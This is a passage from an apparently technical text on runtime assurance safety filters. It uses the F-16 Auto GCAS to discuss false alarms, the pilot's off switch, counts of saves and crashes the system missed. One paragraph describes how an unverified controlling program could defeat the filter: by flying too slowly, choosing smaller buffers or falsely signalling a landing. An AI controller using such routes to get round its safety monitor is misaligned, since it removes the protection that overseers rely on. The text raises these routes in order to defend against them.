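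A faulty navigation unit could cause such an accident. If the unit reported that an upright aircraft was upside down, the system might roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore has hardware and software tests for failures in the components it depends on. Such tests can check for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range.

### The 1.5-second criterion

Pilots regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it begins while they still have the situation under control. In 1995, researchers studied when an alert pilot would act by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery on reaching their own limit of comfort, then rated its timing, its aggressiveness and the anxiety it caused.

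The researchers expressed the results as "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

For the car, the corresponding number is the gap left after an emergency stop, divided by the car's speed. At x1 = −2 and speed 1, the gap is 1.5 units, so the time available is 1.5. If the car keeps that speed, it must brake by x1 = −0.5. A nuisance-free filter would have to start braking between those two points, and every allowance for sensor and model errors would have to fit between them too.

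Barrier filters measure interference by how far they change the original command. The 1.5-second limit is instead based on what pilots would have done, which makes it easier to defend to them, but it depends on the kind of flying those pilots had in mind. A pilot on a low-level mission may accept a much smaller margin. Auto GCAS therefore has two protection levels. "Norm" has adequate buffers for most flying, while "min" uses smaller ones for low-level flight and gives less protection.

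### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is a recovery when no collision was imminent, and a missed detection is a failure to recover when one was. With the same sensors and predictions, a larger buffer reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Many false alarms are acceptable in lift doors, since an unnecessary reopening delays a passenger by only a few seconds. In a fighter, an unnecessary 5 g pull interrupts the mission and may startle the pilot at a bad moment.

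False alarms can also reduce protection against real collisions. During research on the introduction of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98 per cent of ground collisions when switched on, but its false alarms lead pilots to leave it off on 30 per cent of flights. If collisions are equally likely on all flights, it prevents about 69 per cent of them. A version that stops only 90 per cent, but that pilots never turn off, would prevent more collisions.

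The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of deaths caused by F-16s flying into the ground. The benefit to the fleet depends on how many aircraft have the system and how often pilots leave it on. Hobbs and colleagues report that learning the system was 98 per cent reliable made test pilots trust it more.

### The off switch and the proofs

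The proofs for safety filters assume that the filter checks the command in every cycle. Auto GCAS doesn't meet this assumption, because the pilot can turn it off and it is inactive during landing, refuelling and the other exempt conditions.

Turning a filter back on does not always restore its guarantee. If the car's driver turns the filter off, reaches speed 3 at x1 = −2 and then turns the filter back on, the car will hit the wall whatever the filter does. Each time the filter becomes active, the proof applies only if the machine is in the safe set at that moment.

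Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless found that the off switch was important for pilots' trust. F-16 pilots normally want to avoid the ground, so a system they can turn off may save more aircraft than one they cannot override, if the switch makes them more willing to keep the system on.

That reasoning fails if the commands come from an unverified program. The program could fly too slowly for a recovery, select the smaller buffers or falsely signal a landing. Engineers who adapt the design for such a program would have to prevent it from operating the switch and the mode selector, and find another way to handle exemptions that depend on how the aircraft is flying.

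### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps only because it updated its page earlier.

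Counting saves also requires judgement. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves of F-22 fighters, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them, from 2020. They appear to disagree because the available data and the software versions differ. A save is much less doubtful when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, as in May 2016.

### Crashes that the system did not prevent

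Some F-16s have crashed because they did not have the system. In December 2020 a pilot became disoriented at night in cloud over Michigan and flew into a forest. His aircraft had only a warning function, which relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage. During the dive the aircraft was tilted too far for the altimeter to measure its height, so he would have received no warning.

Auto GCAS might not have saved this aircraft either. The aircraft was not tracking GPS satellites, and the pilot had begun to realign its inertial navigation system in flight. If Auto GCAS had treated this as a subsystem failure, it would not have activated.

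Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up the installation of Auto GCAS. The two sides were still testing the new flight software in October, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026).

Other crashes involved conditions in which the system is designed not to act. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* describes an aircraft that lost its navigation and attitude displays in dense cloud. Auto GCAS relies on navigation data, so such a failure would probably disable it too. In December 2014, a pilot in the Middle East descended below the safe minimum altitude for a landing approach, became briefly disoriented and hit the ground, according to the magazine's *Verdict, Controlled Flight Into Terrain*. Even with Auto GCAS installed, its rule against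 recoveries during landing might have blocked one.

A crash in Nevada in April 2018 is harder to explain. A pilot in the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, lost consciousness after reaching more than 8.5 g in a descending half-loop. The executive summary of the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to the loss of consciousness and does not mention Auto GCAS.

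According to the flight data, the pilot stopped controlling the aircraft about 3,500 feet above the ground, while it was falling at about 640 feet per second. Recovery from such a steep dive was impossible below 2,300 feet, which left just under two seconds for a rescue to begin. The pilot began to pull back on the stick again only about a second before impact, at about 400 feet. The safety officer on the ground radioed him to recover just as the aircraft hit.

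### What the F-16 record can establish

The record shows that a filter can act correctly in emergencies too rare and dangerous for ordinary testing. It also includes cases where pilots were actually disoriented or unconscious, which a test pilot flying a planned dive can only imitate.

The total number of crashes the system has prevented is much harder to estimate. It has made twelve saves since late 2014, about one a year, and the earlier period had 2.6 crashes a year. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the number of aircraft and their missions changed and only part of the fleet had the system. A proper comparison would need similar squadrons flying similar missions over the same years, with and without the system. The Michigan and Taiwan crashes don't provide that comparison, because they are single accidents in different fleets.

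The published counts also omit false recoveries and the hours pilots flew with the system off. The Air Force should have data on the recoveries, since Auto GCAS is required to record each one. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge how well the 1.5-second criterion has worked in service.

The record also does not show how Auto GCAS would handle hostile commands, because pilots do not search for gaps in the terrain map.

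### Unmanned aircraft and learned controllers

ASTM standard F3269 covers runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe its architecture as a Simplex design with several recovery functions.

The recovery functions can guard against different hazards, such as the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Their recoveries can conflict, as in the earlier example of the ground and the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues call the design of multiple recoveries an active area of research. One approach is to combine the protections. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft.

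The 1.5-second limit was based on pilots' comfort and the risk that false alarms would make them distrust the filter. Neither concern applies when a learned controller flies with no pilot aboard, so designers could choose larger buffers. However, each unnecessary recovery would still interrupt the mission and could force the aircraft into the path of another.

Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) describes the US Air Force's plan for autonomous aircraft that would accompany crewed fighters, with one pilot commanding a whole formation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in an F-16 piloted by AI in May 2024 as part of that effort. His flight demonstrated confidence in the aircraft, but such a flight would count as evidence for runtime assurance only with a record of which layer could override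 the AI, how often it did so and whether a human pilot intervened.

### Service evidence for shields

The F-16 record covers a switching filter, and the Robotarium's record covers a year of operation with a barrier filter. The shield studies described earlier offer no comparable service record. Könighofer and colleagues tested their shields in the game Snake, Corsi and colleagues on simulated robots, and Heck and colleagues in simulated drone deliveries. Hobbs and colleagues classify published applications of runtime assurance in a table, and only one entry explicitly refers to temporal-logic requirements.

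In simulation, researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without the shield, which they cannot do with service records. But simulations cannot show whether a shield's finite model includes everything that happens over years of use, such as a worn sensor or an operator who leaves the shield off.
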